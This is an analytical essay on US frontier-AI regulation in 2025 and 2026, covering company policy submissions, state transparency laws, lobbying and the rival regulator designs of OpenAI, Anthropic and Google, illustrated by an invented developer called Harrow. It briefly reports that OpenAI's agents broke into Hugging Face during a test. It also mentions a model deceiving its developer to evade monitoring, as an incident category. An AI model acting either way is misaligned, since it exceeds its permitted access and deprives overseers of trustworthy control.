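Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models. But Google accepted federal regulation of particular uses of AI, based on each industry's existing rules, much as it had in 2023. It preferred technical standards to thresholds written into law, because standards "better keep pace" with the technology. Europe's experience counts against this claim, since its AI standards were still incomplete in January 2026. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Google also didn't want developers to be responsible when customers misuse a model. Under that rule, if criminals used Harrow's model to attack a hospital, Harrow would owe the hospital nothing, even though its own tests had predicted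 the attack.

Meta's main concern was open models. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic, quoted Meta's warning that export controls on such models would let Chinese developers take over the field. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Meta also complained about the cost of complying with different state rules. It listed Microsoft's requests as electricity, public data, worker training and laws against deepfake fraud, but not preemption.

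Anthropic (2025) asked the government to do more. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, give officials secure computers for testing models, have NIST develop tests for national security risks, and tighten controls on chip exports. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. Its latest model had already shown what it called concerning improvements in helping with parts of biological weapons development, but Anthropic wanted officials to build the capacity to judge such evidence before they decided on a requirement. In 2023 its chief executive had asked the Senate for compulsory tests without that condition.

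OpenAI's submission used the word "safety" at least three times, although Platformer counted only one. Two of those uses were about promoting American companies' interests and "pro-growth" policies abroad. Vice President J.D. Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win in AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The companies' choice of words is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. Their requests are better evidence, because an administration keen to please the companies might grant them.

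### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It put no federal duties in their place. Republicans could pass a budget bill in the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concerned money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI rules to stay eligible for additional federal broadband funding.

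Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. That account differs from PYMNTS's summary of Microsoft's March requests, but a company can leave an unpopular request out of a public document and still pursue it with legislators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology advancing so fast, although he found the motives behind it understandable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reports that he wanted the White House and Congress to write a federal transparency standard instead. He objected to preemption without a federal rule, which left room for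 a version that included one.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who worried that the pause would block state laws protecting children online, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut it to five years and exempted some laws. IAPP reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". Section 230 is the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to delete it.

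The margin overstated how firm the opposition was. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep the provision. The 99 who voted to remove it included Cruz, who had spent weeks promoting it but no longer had a deal to defend. Many of the others could still support preemption in another form, and the chairman of the House committee responsible for the issue promised to keep trying.

### The administration's case for one light rule

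Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws, but did not openly call for preemption. The International Center for Law & Economics described the proposal as "Federal Preemption by Other Means". Anthropic praised the plan's support for data centres and safety testing, and repeated that the country still needed transparency standards.

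In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order, which contains the administration's fullest argument for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Federal Register, 2025). The administration argued that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. It claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, for example, might make a model give false answers to avoid unequal results. It also argued that states regulate beyond their borders and that the country must not delay while it is racing its adversaries.

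The argument about borders is the strongest of these for frontier models. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the state with the strictest rule effectively decides for the rest, even though people in Texas cannot vote in California. The start-up argument is much weaker, because the main duties in California's frontier law fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The need for uniformity also does not show that the uniform rule should be light, since a strict federal statute would replace 50 rules with one just as a light one would.

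An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to list the most onerous ones. States with listed laws would lose access to part of their broadband funding, as far as the law allowed. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That step threatened the new transparency laws most directly, but an agency can override state law only by using powers Congress has given it, and Congress had never asked the commission to regulate AI models.

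Trump also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, and told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. The White House released the proposal on 20 March 2026. According to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it set out six objectives for Congress and the kinds of state law that Congress should displace. The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development. It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and to rely instead on existing agencies and industry standards, as Google had recommended since 2023.

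Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported that the framework also covered unauthorised digital copies of people and the effect of data centres on household electricity bills. These are real problems, but solving them would not help an official who had three weeks to decide about Harrow's model. The Consumer Federation of America called the four-page document "light on substance" and wanted more money for the agencies that protect consumers. Congress could still develop the framework into a strong law, but as written it was much clearer about restrictions on states than about the duties of developers.

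### Transparency laws in California and New York

In July 2025, a week after the moratorium failed, Anthropic proposed a federal standard. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and lying about following the framework would be illegal. Anthropic suggested covering, for example, companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment, and it wanted the government to review these figures periodically. Officials would not approve models or choose the tests. Anthropic argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date.

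California adopted much the same design. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the report Newsom had commissioned after his veto. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

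New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and brought the bill close to the Californian law.

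| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that have over $500 million in annual revenue | The same group |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
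| Maximum fine, sought by the Attorney General | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| How the details can change | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year, and the legislature decides | The new office can write rules |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's law is better able to keep up with AI because it created an office that can revise some requirements without a new statute. California's legislature receives a yearly recommendation on whether to change its law's threshold, but the old threshold stays unless legislators act.

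Neither state can stop Harrow's launch under these laws. Harrow would have to publish its assessment, so the hospitals might learn about the danger in time. But if its framework allowed release with a filter that Harrow considered good enough, the launch would be legal. Even if the launch were illegal, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, far below the $180 million needed to deter Harrow. Punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

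Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval, but it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The bill's duties were close to Anthropic's own proposal and existing practice, so the endorsement committed it to little that was new. Still, it showed that the company was willing to let a state act first when Congress had not. Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's original bill. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called it too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies.

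In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, so it would have had no new duties. Newsom and the legislature accepted only a small part of this idea, allowing state officials to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal policy, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the New York law in December, and both asked Congress for a national law.

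A company's praise for a bill after it has passed is poor evidence of motive, because the company can no longer change the text and has to deal with the officials who will enforce it.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

By 2026 OpenAI used the term "reverse federalism" for reaching a national rule through state laws. Several large states would pass nearly identical laws, and Congress would later make the shared version national. Illinois's SB 315 offered a chance to extend this pattern. The bill built on the same kind of published safety framework and would also require outside auditors to check developers.

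The plan fits OpenAI's earlier complaint about a patchwork better than it may seem. Matching laws in California, New York and Illinois would spare a developer most of the cost of complying with different rules, and states could pass them without waiting for Congress. Legislators in each new state could also see how the existing laws were working, which would be an advantage over a federal statute written from nothing.

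But copied laws are hard to revise together. Suppose three states adopt the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and better training methods then make it too high. Each state would have to change its own figure, and the first to do so would break the uniformity that companies were promised. This would give companies reasonable grounds to oppose every improvement. The states could avoid this by agreeing in advance to update their figures on the same date, on the advice of a shared panel of experts.

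The strength of a federal law also depends on which state law Congress copies. If a later state requires audits, a national law modelled on California's would remove that requirement while appearing to adopt the states' approach. A company would ask Congress to start from the strictest state law if it wanted strong uniform rules, or from the oldest if it wanted weak ones.

### Lobbying and election money

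Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. These increases suggest that both companies wanted much more influence in Washington than before. Meta spent roughly $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025, but those totals cover all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's use of social media. The filings list the bills and subjects a company discussed, but not its position or how much it spent on each, so readers can't tell from them whether it tried to strengthen or weaken a bill.

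Election spending is easier to interpret, because political groups announce whom they support. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It supports a single national framework and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

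Meta set up its own groups for state elections. It formed its California group in August 2025, a month before it called SB 53 a positive step. PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported that the company had already spent $518,000 that spring lobbying against some technology bills.

On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. The group opposes preemption unless a strong federal law replaces state rules, a position close to what Amodei had written about the moratorium.

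A gift of $20 million is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than an endorsement, especially since the laws it was defending bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Anthropic may also have acted out of self-interest, because a company that already publishes its framework loses less from a transparency law than one that doesn't. The evidence about OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI welcomed New York's law while its president, Brockman, and his wife helped pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. They gave their own money, so the donation can't be treated as company policy, but it is reasonable to doubt that OpenAI's leaders agreed with one another.

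Election results are an even weaker measure of what voters think of AI regulation. One advertisement against Bores criticized his former employer, the software company Palantir, for its work for the immigration authorities. If such an advertisement defeats a candidate, other legislators may become more cautious about AI bills, even though voters were never asked about AI.

### What researchers have found about influence

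Most of the companies' influence leaves no record of this kind, so Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry affects regulation. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions before anyone drafts a rule, came up in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information, such as withholding it or releasing it selectively, in nine. The status that industry figures enjoy among officials came up in seven, as did influence over the media. The experts worried mostly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

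The March 2025 submissions show how agenda-setting can work. OpenAI and Google presented the patchwork of state laws to officials as a problem, and preemption was the obvious answer to it. The administration later cited the same problem to justify its order. But Trump's advisers had their own reasons to dislike state regulation, so the similarity doesn't prove that the companies persuaded them.

The interview counts are similarly limited. They show how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or how much it changes policy. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting and seven mentioned status, but that might only mean agenda-setting is easier to notice. With only 17 interviewees, replacing a few of them could also change the order. The study is most useful for identifying channels to investigate.

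Newer studies have looked at what companies write. Tran and colleagues counted citations in federal comments, and Pielemeier and colleagues compared policy statements. Both methods can reveal what a company leaves out, and both are easier to repeat and check than interviews. But a public submission contains only the requests a company is willing to defend in public, and Microsoft's part in the fight over the moratorium suggests that such submissions may omit a lot.

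None of this evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires proof that the industry's actions moved policy away from the public interest. The evidence that would come closest to meeting it is a series of drafts of a law, together with the company's private requests for changes. Even the documents that TIME obtained from Brussels did not establish whether OpenAI's lobbying had changed the AI Act.

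## June 2026: the regulators that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a design for federal regulation of frontier models in June 2026. All three now wanted a specialist body to oversee developers and wanted outsiders to check developers' work. They disagreed about whether officials should be able to stop a dangerous model, and about what should happen to state laws such as California's SB 53.

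### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asked Congress to make government testing compulsory for the most capable models, but to let developers decide whether to release them. This was stricter than the voluntary partnership with the government that OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, but less strict than the licences it had asked for in 2023.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would run the tests. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough experts and equipment.

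From then on, a developer would have to submit a new frontier model to CAISI before releasing it to the public. CAISI would examine the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

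A good argument for starting this way is that an inexperienced agency will make mistakes, and under this design they can't keep a useful model off the market. The agency's advice would also carry some weight, because a developer that ignored a published government warning might lose customers. Victims could cite the warning in court, since OpenAI opposed any blanket protection from liability.

The deadline is a bigger weakness than the missing veto. Suppose CAISI has enough staff to evaluate six models a year on time, but developers submit ten. The other four could reach the public without a completed government evaluation, and a developer in a hurry would gain from a smaller CAISI budget. Congress could reduce this problem by letting CAISI extend the deadline when early results suggest that a model is dangerous.

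OpenAI wanted federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, also worried that this could happen before the federal system was able to work. Congress could displace the state laws on the day it passed the statute, but many of the tests and certified assessors that the federal system needs do not exist yet. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either enacted or working. Congress could remove the doubt by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed, say, its first five evaluations.

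Khan also pointed out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

A test before public release would miss any model that a company uses only internally, so OpenAI also wanted outside organisations, certified by CAISI, to assess developers periodically. The assessors would first examine powerful internal models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. But the blueprint mentions only "deployed models" in its duty to report incidents. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The duty might not have covered that incident, depending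 on how Congress defined "deployed".

The remaining duties mostly follow state laws and bills. Developers would publish safety frameworks, protect model weights and whistleblowers, and hire an auditor every year. As in March 2025, OpenAI was partly offering things it already did in return for a ban on state rules. But this proposal goes well beyond the 2025 offer, because it would also make government tests compulsory for OpenAI's competitors and require developers to publish the findings.

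### Anthropic's menu of ways to block a model

Anthropic published its proposal on 10 June. A year earlier it had asked only for transparency, not for government approval of models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. One of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The company now believed that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments needed legal authority to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

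The full proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would take longer to become too high as training methods improve.

The financial condition would exempt a start-up that earns $30 million and spends $100 million, no matter how dangerous its model is. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. Anthropic also suggested that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

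Covered developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could make the other three risks worse.

They would publish the results when they released a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, they would also publish a risk report covering all the models they offered to customers and any much riskier ones they used internally. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review that included any disagreements with the developer.

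Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the agency, as California does, but it leaves out California's shorter deadline for imminent danger. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

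For blocking a model, Anthropic offered legislators a set of options instead of a single design. An agency would look for any of four violations:

- the developer has not published a required report, or the independent evaluation is missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in use.

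The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model that people were already using.

Anthropic also listed ways to stop officials from abusing this power. Legislators could make the agency go to court for every penalty. In an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a judge upheld it. Legislators could also let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal. These safeguards matter because a government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

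But some of the safeguards would make the power much weaker. If government scientists used classified information to identify a danger that both the developer and its evaluator had missed, an agency limited to the four violations could do nothing about it. Legislators could solve this by letting the agency order a second independent evaluation, which would give it new evidence without letting it block a model on its opinion alone.

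The timing of the evaluation is also a problem. The framework requires the evaluator to review the developer's most recent risk report, but not before a new model is released. If a developer released a model just after publishing one report, almost six months could pass before it had to publish the next. To stop dangerous releases, a law would have to require the evaluator's findings before the release.

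Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to override only state rules on the same specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks. A developer that complied with the federal rules could still be sued.

Anthropic supported rules that could delay its own next model, which is evidence that it took the risks seriously. But a company that proposes several options can take credit for the strongest and later lobby for the weakest. The draft bill that leaked in October was better evidence of which options Anthropic preferred.

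### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google opposed a central AI regulator in 2023, but its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June, proposed one outside the government. The frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, would be a self-regulatory organization, meaning a private, industry-funded body that makes binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Google's examples included NERC and FINRA, which write such rules for the power grid and for brokerage firms. It also cited the American Medical Association, which is a poor comparison because state boards, not the association, license doctors.

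Google's main argument was that FARO could keep up with the technology. It could pay market salaries to hire people who understand frontier models, and its staff could hold security clearances. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it and hold an "ultimate veto".

A supervisor can't use a veto to add a missing rule. Google didn't say whether FARO's supervisor could order a new rule, as NERC's supervisor can, or write one itself, as FINRA's can. If it could do neither, FARO's members could avoid an inconvenient rule by never proposing it.

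Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google proposed an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though it called this inadequate. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would then replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could substantially help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test did not include loss of control, which OpenAI and Anthropic both covered.

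Until FARO had technical standards, each developer would write and publish its own safety framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own procedures. Google argued that established audit firms could do this work, which would allow audits to start before people agree on how to measure a model's danger.

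The audits came with three protections for developers. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, a developer could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished the report, and only FARO would receive the final version. FARO could publish a summary that leaves out the security weaknesses thieves could use, so the risk of theft is not a reason to keep the whole report secret. The standard set of documents is more worrying, because an auditor who can't ask for anything else could miss a late change to a model, much as some federal officials missed Boeing's change to the 737 MAX's software.

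Google wanted auditors to eventually examine the models themselves against FARO's standards, but it set no date for this. To avoid a delay like the one over NERC's cold-weather standard, a statute could require FARO to adopt its first testing standard within a year and let the supervising agency write one if FARO missed that deadline.

### The three designs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
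|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, and CAISI once it has the capacity. Certified outsiders also make periodic assessments. | The developer and an independent evaluator. A government agency might later do the evaluator's work. | The developer. Auditors at first check only its procedures. |
| Who sets standards | CAISI develops standards for evaluations and assessors. | Developers write their own safety frameworks. The government sets standards for evaluators and may add rules. | FARO, working with federal experts. |
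| Who can stop a release | Only the developer. | An agency or a court, depending on the option legislators choose. | The developer. FARO's rules bind it, but Google does not mention a power to refuse a release. |
| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI, and developers hire their auditors. | Developers engage evaluators, possibly through government or pooled funding. | The industry funds FARO, and developers hire their auditors. |
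| What is public | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response. | Safety frameworks, test summaries, risk reports and the evaluator's review. | Safety frameworks. Audit reports stay confidential. |
| How rules change | CAISI updates its methods and takes on new duties in stages. | An agency reviews the law's scope every year and may get wider rulemaking powers. | FARO revises its standards, subject to a federal veto. |
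| State law | Federal law displaces state laws on the same frontier risks. | States keep their powers unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. | The federal government should lead on national security, but the frontier proposal has no explicit preemption clause. |

FARO could probably change a rule fastest, because it would have expert staff and might not have to follow federal rulemaking procedure. But it would have the weakest information at first, because it would rely on developers' attestations and on auditors who did not test the models. CAISI would have the best information but no power to act on it. Anthropic's agency could have both the information and the power to act on it, if legislators chose the stronger options.

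### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, trains its next model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $2 billion a year from AI. In its tests, people with no training in biology get much further in planning a biological weapon with the model than without it. Harrow adds a filter, but a hired tester bypasses it in two days. Harrow's managers still consider the remaining risk acceptable and plan to launch in six weeks.

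Under OpenAI's design, Harrow submits the model to CAISI. Suppose Congress has set a 30-day deadline, and on day 25 CAISI confirms the problem and recommends that Harrow withhold the model's biological abilities until it has a better filter. Harrow can launch anyway, as long as it publishes the finding and its reasons for launching. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, but this wouldn't rule out Harrow's model, which has undergone one, even though the result was bad. If CAISI hadn't finished by day 30 because it was short of staff, Harrow could launch without waiting for the result.

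Under Anthropic's design, the outcome depends on what the evaluator has reported by launch day and which powers legislators have given the agency. If the evaluator examines the model before the launch and reports a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency has grounds to act. With the strongest powers, it can order Harrow not to release the model. If it has to go to court, it can ask for a temporary order while the judge considers the case. But if the evaluator isn't due to report for another four months and Harrow has judged the risk acceptable in its own assessment, an agency that can act only on the four violations may have no case on launch day.

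Under Google's design, Harrow checks its own safety framework. If the framework allows release once managers judge a filter adequate, their judgment is enough for Harrow to attest truthfully that it followed the framework. Harrow must also attest that it applied appropriate standards, but until FARO adopts some, Harrow largely decides which are appropriate. The yearly auditor may arrive months later and confirm, in a report the public never sees, that the managers held the required meeting.

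Google also wanted developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually capable in sensitive areas such as this one. Officials might then learn of the danger before the launch, but they would have to persuade Harrow to wait. Once FARO had a standard for biological safeguards, a failure of Harrow's filter would break a binding rule, and FARO could punish the company. Congress would have to decide whether FARO could also stop the launch.

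None of this would prevent the EU's AI Office from restricting the model in Europe, where it already has the power to do so.

### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different position on 10 August, arguing in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that AI becomes most dangerous when a few companies or governments control it. He said that if only one person had a superhuman AI hacker, they could break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, people would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. Defenders would also have more computing power than criminals. He concluded that restricting what people can do with AI would remove these defences. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead.

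Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as rejecting the premise of pre-release review. Zuckerberg did reject any review that could delay a launch, but he also proposed that developers share copies of their models with the government during training, for "government use and review". Officials could then use a model to look for and fix weaknesses in critical systems before criminals had it. They would see Harrow's model earlier than under any of the June designs, but could not stop its release. Axios reported that Meta's own independent board would approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check whether the company met them.

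Zuckerberg's argument works better for software than for biology. A hospital may be able to install a security patch overnight, but a new virus can spread while scientists are still developing a vaccine, and it can evolve to evade one. He wrote that biological risk calls for extra humility because it has few precedents, and that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely caused serious trouble with them. This record is less reassuring if many would-be attackers failed for lack of expertise, which a capable model could supply.

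His proposal to share models during training would be useful even to a regulator with blocking power. If officials started testing Harrow's model two months before training ended, they would need less time afterward, but they would still have to test the finished model with its filter.

Meta was more cautious than the other developers in dealing with the government. In June it was the only major AI developer that had not voluntarily submitted its models for review, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, though Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement soon. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Zuckerberg called President Trump in the week of 17 August and raised concerns about a national AI regulator.

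Microsoft's position is harder to establish. A 2023 Microsoft paper proposed licences for frontier models and for the data centres that run them. Pielemeier and colleagues still relied on that paper for Microsoft's position when they compared the companies in November 2026. They also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Engadget reported that Microsoft had agreed to give CAISI early access to new models, but a voluntary agreement is much weaker than a licence.

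Microsoft still seems to want clear federal rules and some government testing. We don't know whether it would support a bill that let officials refuse to approve its next model. Its reported support for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws doesn't answer this, because a company could want federal licensing while opposing state rules. Its 2023 proposal is weak evidence of what it would accept now, because no such bill was close to passing then.

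### Who writes the rules, and for which harms

Smaller developers had reason to fear rules designed by the largest ones. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, an AI company founded in Toronto, among the competitors that pushed back against the calls for regulation, and link to its post on who gets to define the rules for AI. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also worried about relying on a few American companies. After the US government restricted foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models in June, he told Fortune (2026) that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk". The headline of an opinion piece by Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, called the alternative to countries having their own AI "digital serfdom".

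Gomez was talking about access to models, but the same worry applies to FARO. Google hoped that other countries would automatically accept any model FARO had verified. If Canada agreed, a body funded and partly run by Cohere's largest competitors would help decide which models counted as safe in Cohere's home market.

The proposals differ in how they treat a growing company. Anthropic proposed a financial condition that would exempt most small developers. OpenAI wanted to test only the most capable systems, and wrote that regulation should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Google proposed no minimum revenue, so a newcomer with few customers would have to join FARO, and probably help pay for it, as soon as it trained a model above the threshold. Congress could make membership affordable by setting fees in proportion to revenue, but the newcomer would still have to follow rules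 that its rivals had helped to write.

FARO's independence would depend heavily on its board, but Google did not say how many directors would be independent or who would appoint them. On a board of nine with four industry representatives, the companies would need only one more vote to defeat a rule. Google's own examples include a better arrangement. Congress had the Securities and Exchange Commission appoint the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors.

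FARO would also have unusually few members. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, whereas FINRA regulates thousands of firms with different interests. Five companies could agree among themselves more easily, and there would be few smaller members to object. Google proposed government supervision to address such concerns. This would help only if the agency had enough experts to tell when FARO's advice was self-serving, but Google proposed FARO partly because government agencies struggle to hire such people.

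Civil society groups were also concerned about which harms the regulators would cover. Pielemeier and colleagues, whose project studies public participation in AI governance, called for rules that are inclusive and based on human rights, while all three June designs concentrate on catastrophes. If a hiring model rejected qualified applicants because of their race, none of the proposed frontier bodies would probably intervene. The same dispute over discrimination arose during the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which also ended with a short list of catastrophic risks.

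The companies answered that other laws should deal with other harms. Anthropic chose risks that it considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and left matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. OpenAI wanted states to continue working on energy, education and the protection of young people. Google proposed separate federal measures on children, privacy and work. A short list of risks also helps a small agency concentrate on the dangers that no other agency is watching.

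But somebody has to decide when to add a new danger to the list. Anthropic expected its four categories to change but didn't say who would change them. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the tests with academics, other agencies and the companies being tested. FARO's board would presumably decide for FARO. Legislators could give outsiders a formal role by letting an independent scientific panel propose new categories and requiring the regulator to respond publicly within, say, 90 days.

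AI executives made a related proposal to G7 leaders for a US-led standards body. A Brookings commentary compared the companies to sovereign powers offering terms to other governments, but advised the G7 to accept the offer if governments made the standards enforceable. For FARO, this would mean giving the supervising agency the power to require FARO to write a rule, and to punish a developer if FARO would not.

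## June to December 2026: the White House reviews models without a new law

The regulators that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed in June 2026 all depended on Congress. The Trump administration wanted to examine dangerous models sooner, so it used powers it already had. On 2 June, the day OpenAI published its proposal, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test some models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them off worldwide.

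### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Trump delayed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the delay to concern that the order could make American companies less competitive.

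The text he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave most of the work to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set up the review, consulting White House advisers and the Commerce Department. Commerce's testing body, CAISI, already had agreements with developers. NIST (2026), its parent agency, wrote in May that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

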